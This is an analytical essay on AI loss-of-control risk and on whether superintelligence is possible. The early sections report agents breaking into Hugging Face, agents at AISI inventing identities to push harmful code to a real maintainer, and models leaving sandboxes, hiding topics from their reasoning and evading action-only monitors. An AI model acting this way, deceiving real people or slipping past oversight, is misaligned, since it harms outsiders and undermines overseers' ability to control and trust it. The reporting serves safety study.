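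METR's account has limits. The investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and their data lacked some of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, although METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The investigation also excluded a later episode on 19 July, when, according to OpenAI as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

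OpenAI's models had run with reduced refusals of hacking requests, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. That is plausible, but developers will keep testing dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, so they need other safeguards that still work during those tests.

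### When a model treats real people as simulated

A similar incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. On 28 July it noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. Nobody is thought to have come to harm.

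Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Claude Mythos 5. That is 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, compared with about 1% for the other models.

AISI had made this easier than it should have been. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that block hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The tasks were nearly impossible, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The Record quotes AISI admitting that its choices enabled the incident "to some degree", although it had not expected behaviour this severe. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, added live monitoring and tighter internet controls, and had then resumed most of its work by October.

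Mythos 5 might be excused if it thought the people were part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by recreating the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

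The excuse is therefore weak for the AISI incident, but stronger for Anthropic's three earlier cases, in which the instructions had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation. Either way, an agent that readily concludes that real people are imaginary is dangerous to them, whatever its goal.

### Newer models and the problem of being watched

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, behaved much better than Mythos 5 when the company tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI saw a similar improvement in a test it based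 on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

These are big improvements, unless the models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic's audit found that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how this suspicion changes behaviour. In a separate test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

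This makes the "weakly implausible" verdict on situational awareness look out of date, at least for recognising tests. But a model that suspects a test almost everywhere will often be right during real tests and will also suspect tests when there are none, as Mythos 5 did in July. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way when it didn't suspect one.

AISI also measured how well models can escape simulated sandboxes when told to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the figures for the weakest sandbox, where a monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. When the model tried to escape, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs across all the sandboxes. If it refused equally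 often in the weakest one, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

The same model was less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox, but better than its predecessors at leaving one unnoticed. Safety therefore depends more on the model's training, because a monitor that checks only actions is less likely to catch the model if that training fails.

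A monitor can do better by reading the model's reasoning, provided the model writes it down. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and let them write only the answer, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use.

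Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI is particularly vulnerable to this because it monitors Astra partly by reading the model's reasoning. It also examines the model's actions and internal activity, but AISI doubts that other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Losing that reasoning would also make incidents harder to investigate. METR could work out why agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the agents had written down their reasons.

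### Which of these are cases of loss of control?

The evidence falls into real incidents, tests of what models tend to do, and tests of what they can do on request.

| Evidence | Did anyone ask for the behaviour? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Real incident: a deviation, and briefly a loss of control on the European definition |
| AISI incident | No, but the test conditions made it easy | Real incident: a deviation |
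| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes, against targets that were supposed to be simulated | Real incidents: deviations, caused largely by human error |
| Mythos 5.2 leaving its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | No | Test of tendency, which suspicion of being tested may distort |
| Mythos 5.2 escaping unnoticed in 45% of attempts | Yes | Test of ability |
| Astra's "Critical" hacking skills | Yes | Test of ability, relevant to misuse as well |

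All the real incidents are deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, since nothing reported suggests damage close to the threshold for bounded loss of control. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, and AISI stopped its agents within about an hour of discovering the problem, according to its *Incident Report*. None of the incidents meets the International AI Safety Report's standard for loss of control either, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

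The Hugging Face case comes closest. For several days, hundreds of agents pursued a project of their own against an outside company, and OpenAI established that its models were responsible only after investigating. It could presumably have switched them off at any time, but that ability was of little use while it didn't know it needed to. The European definition includes a temporary inability to direct a model reliably, and this seems a clear example.

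The break-in matters beyond the test because the agents broke into real computers, and customers set impossible tasks all the time without realising it. The reduced refusals and the focus on hacking were artificial, though, so these incidents don't show how often agents with normal safeguards would do anything similar.

They also provide no evidence about passive loss of control, which Uuk and colleagues left out of their assessment. Bollinger and colleagues consider it the nearer danger because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires. They point to an observatory that has collected hundreds of user reports of deceptive or otherwise worrying behaviour, but these are possible precursors, not confirmed cases.

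### Do today's systems belong in the middle tier?

The middle tier covers systems that are AGI and lack safeguards. The best agents of late 2026 meet the Future of Life Institute's definition of AGI but not DeepMind's. For judging danger, the July incidents matter more than the label, because agents that can divide up work, keep at it for days and break into a well-known company already have much of the generality and autonomy that makes this tier dangerous, even if they would fail at many ordinary office jobs.

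The best commercial models have safeguards. The customer version of Astra has refusal training and a monitor that can stop it, and OpenAI restricts its most advanced hacking abilities to selected users. These safeguards keep it out of the middle tier, though none is reliable enough to do so permanently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had fewer safeguards and were much closer to that tier, although some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also has a protected version. A developer can therefore temporarily move a model up the ladder by changing a test's settings.

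Open models are likely to enter the tier and stay there. In July, experts told Axios that open models would be able to repeat the attack within months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) supports that estimate, since a lag of that length would give open models the abilities of the July agents in early 2027. The developers of an open model cannot monitor or recall a copy on someone else's computer. If someone removes the copy's safeguards, the only remaining protections are the law and the target's own defences.

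## Could a machine be far more intelligent than people?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face surpassed people in speed and numbers, but not in ability at most things. The top tier of the ladder requires a machine that is better than people at most things. Such a machine may not be possible if intelligence has a limit not far above the most intelligent people. That question is separate from, and more basic than, whether present methods can produce one and how quickly.

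### The case against a human ceiling

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person. They call this assumption "no human ceiling". They argue that AI already outperforms everyone at some tasks and that AI systems are becoming more general, and they know of no principled argument that progress should stop at human level.

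Chess is an easy example of the first claim. Programs overtook the world champion in 1997 and kept improving for decades. By 2024 the best one had a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The scale converts a gap of *d* points into an expected share of the points in a match:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

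A rating gap of 761 gives an expected share of 0.988, so the program should take about 99 of every 100 points against the strongest human player in history. This figure is rough because programs and people earn their ratings in separate competitions, but nobody doubts that the program would win.

In Go, a program has passed human level without learning from people. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and improved by playing itself, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*. A neural network suggested moves and predicted the winner, and a search used its suggestions to look ahead. The network then learned from the games to predict moves and winners more accurately, which made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

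According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. Within 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0.

This result answers the common argument that a machine trained on human behaviour can at best equal it. AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules settle who won. Nobody can practise drug trials or peace negotiations like that. Later attacks on KataGo also showed that a program trained by self-play can have weaknesses an amateur could exploit. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that machines can exceed human skill where they can practise quickly and scoring is clear, but much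 weaker evidence elsewhere.

For their second claim, Shah and colleagues relied on models such as OpenAI's o1, which reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming. They admitted that general systems were still well below experts on many tasks. That left a gap in the argument, because the brilliance of a narrow system, such as a chess program, doesn't show that a general system can be brilliant too. Systems built on general models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, such as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. This begins to fill the gap, though mathematics also has clear scoring, since a computer can check a proof.

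The third claim is the weakest. Shah and colleagues call their evidence for it "somewhat anecdotal" because they looked for a counterargument and didn't find one. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the candidate counterarguments are, and several deserve a closer look. There are also more direct reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level.

### What holds brains back

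Brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced the greatest possible amount. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, describes some of the constraints on the brain's evolution. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a much wider canal would make it hard to walk upright. Engineers can often make a computer bigger just by connecting more chips.

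Energy and speed also constrain brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts because the body has to supply that energy from food. A data centre can draw 100 megawatts, five million times as much. Computers currently use energy much less efficiently than brains do, but MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one soon after they became able to. This is speculative, since there is only one case to go on, but it is a better guess than supposing that the first species able to do science was also as good at it as anything could be.

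Some philosophers reject the comparison between brains and computers. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this position to John Searle and Colin McGinn, and describe its strongest version as the claim that intelligence can only emerge from biology. If so, a machine might never truly understand anything. But a chess program wins without understanding chess in that sense, and a risk ladder is about what systems can do. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, a computer could not exactly copy a brain, but it could still outperform one, as pocket calculators do at arithmetic.

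### What digital minds gain from more computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. The comparison with people in the last column is rough.

| Advantage | What a machine can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Read several books in seconds | Read one in several hours |
| Processing speed | Think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once, on more or better chips | Think at about the speed of any other person |
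| Memory | Memorise large parts of the internet and work with whole books at a time | Keep a handful of items in mind |
| Moving between machines | Transfer to a better computer, or run on several | Stay in one brain for life |
| Exact copying | Produce copies that already have everything the original has learned | Teach students for years |
| Shared learning | Pool experience among copies, including the adjustments each one makes to its network | Describe what happened |

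Copying and speed alone might make a machine far more intelligent than people. Suppose a machine is exactly as capable as a human expert in every field. Ten thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do 100,000 years of work in one year. Ten thousand experts would need ten years to do the same work, and a group of that size is at the low end of the collectives that Genewein and colleagues want a superintelligence to beat. So a machine could come close to their standard even if a person could have had every one of its thoughts. Shah and colleagues also expect that merely automating human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could achieve things qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

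The calculation assumes that the copies work together as well as the experts do, but identical copies may have the same weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent. Sharing experience also has limits, because watching a recording of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them.

Machines' ability to communicate quickly might even be a handicap. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues describe, thinks that people form deep ideas about the world because they communicate so slowly. Someone who can say only a few words a second has to work out what matters and guess what the listener already knows. A machine that can exchange whole libraries has less need to do this, so it may never learn to. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but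 it is unclear whether they pick up enough.

### A measure of intelligence without people in it

A scale defined by human performance makes it hard to say what lies above people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, therefore proposed a measure that applies to any agent. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they express this as

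Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, which could be a person, a program or anything else that acts. Each *μ* is an environment, a set of rules that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets for its actions. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simpler environments count more.

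The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Someone who answers 10 has assumed that the simpler rule is more likely. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that make this assumption.

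A toy version with three environments shows how the measure works. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the buttons give a reward only if the agent alternates between them. The third is chess. The bit lengths and rewards are invented.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
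| Alternating buttons pay | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.0010** | **0.2750** | **0.3753** |

The chess program comes last because it can only play chess, and Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue. Their measure therefore distinguishes narrow systems from general ones quite well. The scores put agents in order, but a small difference in score may mean a huge difference in what two agents can do. In the toy example, a perfect agent would score 0.3760, only 0.0007 more than the person, even though it would win every game of chess.

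The order depends partly on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 2 bits and the button games 10 or more, so the chess program would come first. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

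Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the weights altogether. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and people disagree about what "simple" means. This is a good objection to treating the score as the definitive measure of intelligence, but a weaker objection to the idea of a scale that extends above people. Different weights would change the ranking, but some best possible agent would still be at the top, and there is no reason to think it would be human.

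### What AIXI shows

With Legg and Hutter's weights, the best possible agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible course of future events, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because trying something new has a high expected reward whenever the information is likely to be useful later.

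People fall well short of this even in some simple environments. Suppose that on each turn one of two buttons gives a reward, the left if the next binary digit of pi is 0 and the right if it is 1. A very short program can produce these digits, so the environment is simple by Legg and Hutter's standard. AIXI would soon discover the pattern and press the correct button nearly every time. A person would most likely think the rewards were random and do no better than chance.

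AIXI therefore supports the view that intelligence, on at least one reasonable definition, is a continuum that extends above the human level. The mathematics does not single out that level, and nobody has measured where people fall on the scale, so it is hard to say how much room there is above them. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for the information that human senses provide.

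AIXI does not show that anyone can build a machine far more intelligent than people, because no computer can run it. Running it would require calculating *K* for every environment, which no program can do. Programs can approximate AIXI and get closer with more computing power, but the simplest methods are far too slow to be practical. Finding a 100-bit description by trying every possible one would take about 10³⁰ attempts, and each extra bit would double that number. No program can calculate the universal intelligence measure exactly either, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

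AIXI is also the best agent only on average across environments. A specialist may beat it in any one of them, and almost none of them resemble the world people live in. An agent could be excellent at millions of abstract puzzles and poor at medicine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that this average may not be the relevant measure for building useful systems, and suggest that one could restrict it to tasks of human interest but would lose AIXI's guarantees. The standard version of AIXI also isn't part of the world it reasons about, so it can't consider that someone might switch it off or that another AIXI might be competing with it, though recent work has begun to address this.

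### Limits that apply to any mind

Genewein and colleagues list several kinds of limits on what a superintelligence could do, starting with physics. Signals can't travel faster than light, a given space can hold only so much information, and erasing information takes energy. The brain is very far from these limits. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could in theory power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Estimates of how much computing the brain does vary enormously, but 10¹⁵ operations per second is a common one. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the limit would be several thousand times higher than the brain's rate of erasure. Shah and colleagues mention a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, which implies that physics would allow computers to keep doubling in power every 18 months until about 2250.

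Other limits come from how long physical processes take. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a trial needs five years to detect them, however clever the person or machine running it. A machine might need fewer trials because it chose them better, or it might simulate part of the process, but some systems are too complex to simulate accurately. Building things also takes time and materials.

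The work needed to solve some problems also grows faster than computing power can. Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest route through 20 towns and checks every possibility. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and adding a 21st town multiplies that number by 20. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more towns in the same time. In practice, delivery companies use shortcuts that quickly find very good routes, and the theoretical limits often apply only to the hardest cases or to perfect answers.

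Logic imposes limits that no amount of computing power can remove. No program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop, and any consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Incomplete information also imposes limits. For example, nobody can measure the atmosphere precisely enough to forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

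None of these limits is known to lie near human level. The physical ones are far above it, and the others apply to people at least as strictly as to machines. We can't tell from these limits whether people already achieve most of what intelligence can achieve. In noughts and crosses people do, since any careful adult can play perfectly and a superintelligence could only draw. Nobody knows whether curing ageing is more like noughts and crosses or more like chess, where the best machines easily beat the best people.

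### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "far more intelligent than people" may not mean anything. He sees intelligence as many different abilities, rather than a single scale that runs from mice through people to machines. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. He also expects that a mind designed to excel at one kind of thinking will be worse at another.

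The AI researcher François Chollet took a similar position the same year in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that all intelligence is specialised for particular problems, and that human intelligence is specialised for being human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

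These arguments are a serious problem for the idea that intelligence is a single score, like an IQ that could rise to 10,000. The uneven abilities of current models support these arguments. But one mind can be superior to another without any common scale. If a machine is at least as good as people at every ability that matters, and much better at many of them, we can call it superior without deciding how much each ability counts relative to the others. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence works this way, because it requires better performance on virtually all tasks.

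Trade-offs between abilities make it harder to build a machine far more intelligent than people, but mainly when resources are fixed. A brain that devoted more of its 20 watts to arithmetic would have less for recognising faces, whereas engineers can add hardware for arithmetic to a computer without taking any from its other abilities. The machine could also be a collection of specialised systems that pass work to one another, so its abilities would not have to share a single design. Kelly may be right that some abilities would still conflict, but he would need to show that the conflicts begin at human level.

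The theorems have less force than they seem to, because most of the problems in that average have no pattern, which makes past experience useless for solving them. The real world is full of patterns. For example, dropped objects keep falling, and people who were angry this morning are often still angry at lunchtime. In any world like this one, a method that looks for such patterns will beat one that doesn't, even though it has no advantage when averaged across all imaginable worlds. Legg and Hutter's measure likewise avoids the theorems because it gives more weight to environments with simple rules.

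### Is human-like learning intractable?

Another objection takes the form of a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that building a human-like mind by machine learning is "intractable". An intractable problem takes astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs, as *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* explains. If matching people by machine learning is intractable, surpassing them by the same method looks hopeless.

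The proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with advantages that no real engineer has. She can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour, and the program only has to do slightly better than chance.

To show that Dr. Ingenia can't do this in a reasonable time, van Rooij and colleagues connect her task to a problem that experts already consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers. They are promised that either a short program can predict every answer or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must say which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on these examples and check whether the resulting program did noticeably better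 than a coin toss. That would solve the intractable problem, so she can't have such a method.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in the proof. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof shows only that no fast method works on *every* set of examples that a computer can efficiently generate, including sets designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player, for instance, nearly always makes legal moves. Nobody has shown that learning this kind of behaviour is as hard as learning the worst possible set of examples.

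He also shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. Replacing human behaviour with labelled photographs doesn't change the mathematics, so the proof would imply that learning to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, is intractable. Programs have done that well since 2012. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light.

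One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can follow almost any procedure, including a cryptographic one. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that the written steps might make the procedure easy to learn. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like learning is tractable. Human behaviour may still be too hard to learn from examples, but van Rooij and colleagues have not proved it.

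Van Rooij and her colleagues have not withdrawn their claim that no amount of training will bring AI systems to human-level cognition. She repeats it in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a 2026 announcement of a new paper, and cites the earlier research as support. In 2024, she and her colleagues warned that impressive systems don't refute the claim, because performance might not scale up to more complex situations. That is a fair warning about extrapolating from demonstrations, but it doesn't prove the claim.

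Even if the proof were sound, superintelligence would still be possible in principle. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, which means a suitable program exists. They deny only that anyone can feasibly find it by learning. Their proof is also about imitating people. AlphaGo Zero surpassed people at Go without imitating them, and a machine that discovered better medicines wouldn't have to choose them as a human chemist does.

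### Would more intelligence make much difference?

A machine might be far more intelligent than people and still accomplish little more. Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems that require experiments and time. Chollet adds that people with extremely high IQs rarely achieve anything extraordinary, because circumstances hold them back. He thinks most human ability lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains.

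This is the most persuasive objection, because intelligence can't overcome some kinds of ignorance. Dominitz and Manski give the example of missing data. In July 2025, 67% of the households approached for a major American employment survey responded. Suppose that half of those who responded gave a certain answer. If nothing is known about the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 34% (if none of them would have given it) to 66% (if all of them would). Asking a million more households doesn't narrow this range if a third of them also ignore the survey. For an election poll with a 2% response rate, the same calculation gives a range of 1% to 99%.

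A superintelligence with the same data would face the same range. Dominitz and Manski explain that only a different kind of data or an additional assumption can narrow the range, and that stronger assumptions are less credible. They see no sign that current AI methods will handle this better than people do. Medicine has a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on the other treatment.

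When a set of data can't answer a question, other data are often available, but finding them takes intelligence. If some people didn't answer a survey about income, for example, tax records might reveal what they earn. A clever investigator thinks of checking those records, gets permission and notices when they are misleading. A fixed set of data therefore firmly limits what a machine can learn, but a machine that can collect more data is much less limited. How much less depends on what it has access to, which its owners may be able to control.

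Chollet's comparison between people is also weaker evidence than it looks. Human brains are all about the same size and speed, and even a genius has only one body and 24 hours a day, so we can infer little from the differences between people about a machine with thousands of copies. He is right that a genius raised without civilisation would achieve almost nothing, but a machine would start with civilisation's books and tools, as people do.

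Economists and forecasters make a more general case for diminishing returns. Fisher and Severini discuss Theodore Modis's argument that anything subject to competition follows an S-curve, rising quickly before it levels off. They also cite research by Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so maintaining the same rate of discovery takes ever more effort. Both arguments bear on how fast AI will advance, but neither gives a reason to expect progress to level off at human ability. Modis's own record illustrates how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use that levelled off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online. He offered the curve as an illustration, not as a firm forecast.

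A small advantage can outweigh luck over many rounds. Poker involves luck and hidden cards, yet a program has beaten the best human players. A player who wins 51% of independent rounds will be ahead after 10,000 of them about 98% of the time. Trading, hacking and advertising offer that many rounds, especially to a machine running many copies of itself. A war or a coup may offer only one, so a much less intelligent opponent could still win by luck.

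## How far towards superintelligence could present methods go?

Present methods might stall at human level even if no law of physics or logic keeps machines there. Genewein and colleagues see four routes from AGI to superintelligence. One is for AI to speed up AI research. The other three are more computing power and data, new methods, and large groups of AI agents working together, all of which would work even if people kept doing all the research.

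### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to estimate the growth of effective compute. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance to about a third each year. Researchers measured this partly on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, by tracking how much computing power it took to match its score in later years. Together the trends give

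1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 a year because each figure is uncertain. If all three trends last ten years, effective compute will grow by a factor of ten billion (10¹⁰). For each copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

Small errors in the yearly growth rate become huge over a decade. One estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, effective compute would grow 22.5-fold a year, and after ten years it would be more than 3,000 times their rounded estimate.

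Spending is the trend least likely to last. If it grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, it would increase by a factor of about 9,500. A company that now spends $10 billion a year on hardware would then spend $95 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. Five years of such growth would take it to about $1 trillion, which is enormous but imaginable. The table gives the total growth if some of the trends stop.

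| What keeps growing | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4 times (4.5, rounded down) | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | About 8 times | About 58 times |

If spending grew for five years and then levelled off, the total would still grow about 100-million-fold over ten years (10⁵ × 4⁵), a hundredth of the headline figure.

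Genewein and colleagues calculate that, even at the second row's rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices have fallen faster than that since 2023. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year, depending on the study, though competition between sellers explains some of the fall.

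The largest known training run has hardly grown since Grok 3, so one part of the trend has already faltered. Developers may be using their computing power for other things, such as running models for customers, so this is weaker evidence of a slowdown in total compute than in the size of single models.

### What more computing power buys

A model's errors tend to fall predictably as developers add computing power, roughly according to a power law:

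error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is compute, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to past results. With an illustrative *b* of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 11%. Ten such increases would multiply compute by the full ten billion and leave about a third of the original error.

Even a modest fall in errors can matter a lot on long jobs. Suppose a model's error rate on each step of a job fell in the same proportion, from 3% to 1%. It would then complete 82% of 20-step jobs instead of 54%, and 37% of 100-step jobs instead of 5%. Nobody has a reliable formula for converting prediction error into useful ability, so Genewein and colleagues allow for anything between steady and exponential growth in what models can do. They also warn against crediting computing power alone. A chess program that only examined more positions would never have become very good,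 and the big gains came from learning which positions to examine.

New methods could provide similar gains in other fields. Developers currently train a model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and learns from its scores. Once deployed, it can use extra computing power to reason before it answers. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to cost as much as text prediction or more.

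They also report fairly broad agreement among researchers that this recipe will not produce AGI without additions. A trained model does not keep learning from its work as a new employee does. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, and it still struggles to make decisions in situations that change as it acts.

Some of these problems look like ordinary engineering. In a transformer, the standard network design, doubling the length of a text quadruples the work of relating every word to every other word. In newer designs such as Mamba, the work only doubles, which could let a model read continuously for as long as it runs. A more radical change, such as chips that imitate neurons, might bring larger gains, but Genewein and colleagues consider such a change close to impossible to predict. The transformer dates only from 2017, so another change of that size could come within a decade.

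### Thirty thousand copies

Copying and speed alone could bring a group of expert-level machines close to the threshold for superintelligence. Thirty thousand human experts do 300,000 person-years of work in ten years, and 30,000 equally capable copies running at ten times human speed would do the same amount in one year.

The copies have to match experts, not just the median person, because 30,000 average people could not replace a physics institute however long they worked. The copies also have to be affordable. If running ten times faster takes ten times the computing power, the group needs as much computing power as 300,000 copies running at ordinary speed. A developer that could afford 1,000 copies at first would need 300 times as much effective compute. It would have that in about two and a half years if all three growth trends continued, or in about four years if spending stayed flat.

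The speed of the copies matters as well as their number, because some work has to happen in order. A mathematician cannot build on a result before somebody has found it. If 300,000 copies ran at human speed for a year, they would supply the same number of person-years, but none of them could follow a line of thought for longer than a year. At ten times human speed, each copy could do the equivalent of ten years' work in that year.

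Experiments do not speed up with the thinking. If the experts would spend a fraction *w* of their ten years waiting for results, and the machines have to wait just as long, the machines need

10*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 9*w* years

Suppose a group of AI systems works ten times as fast as people on a project that would take people ten years. If none of that time is spent waiting for experiments, the group finishes in one year. If a tenth of it is waiting, the group needs 1.9 years, and if three tenths is waiting, 3.7 years. The group would therefore be fastest in mathematics and much slower in drug development, where patients would take just as long to recover. Running more experiments at once could shorten the wait, but that takes laboratories as well as computers.

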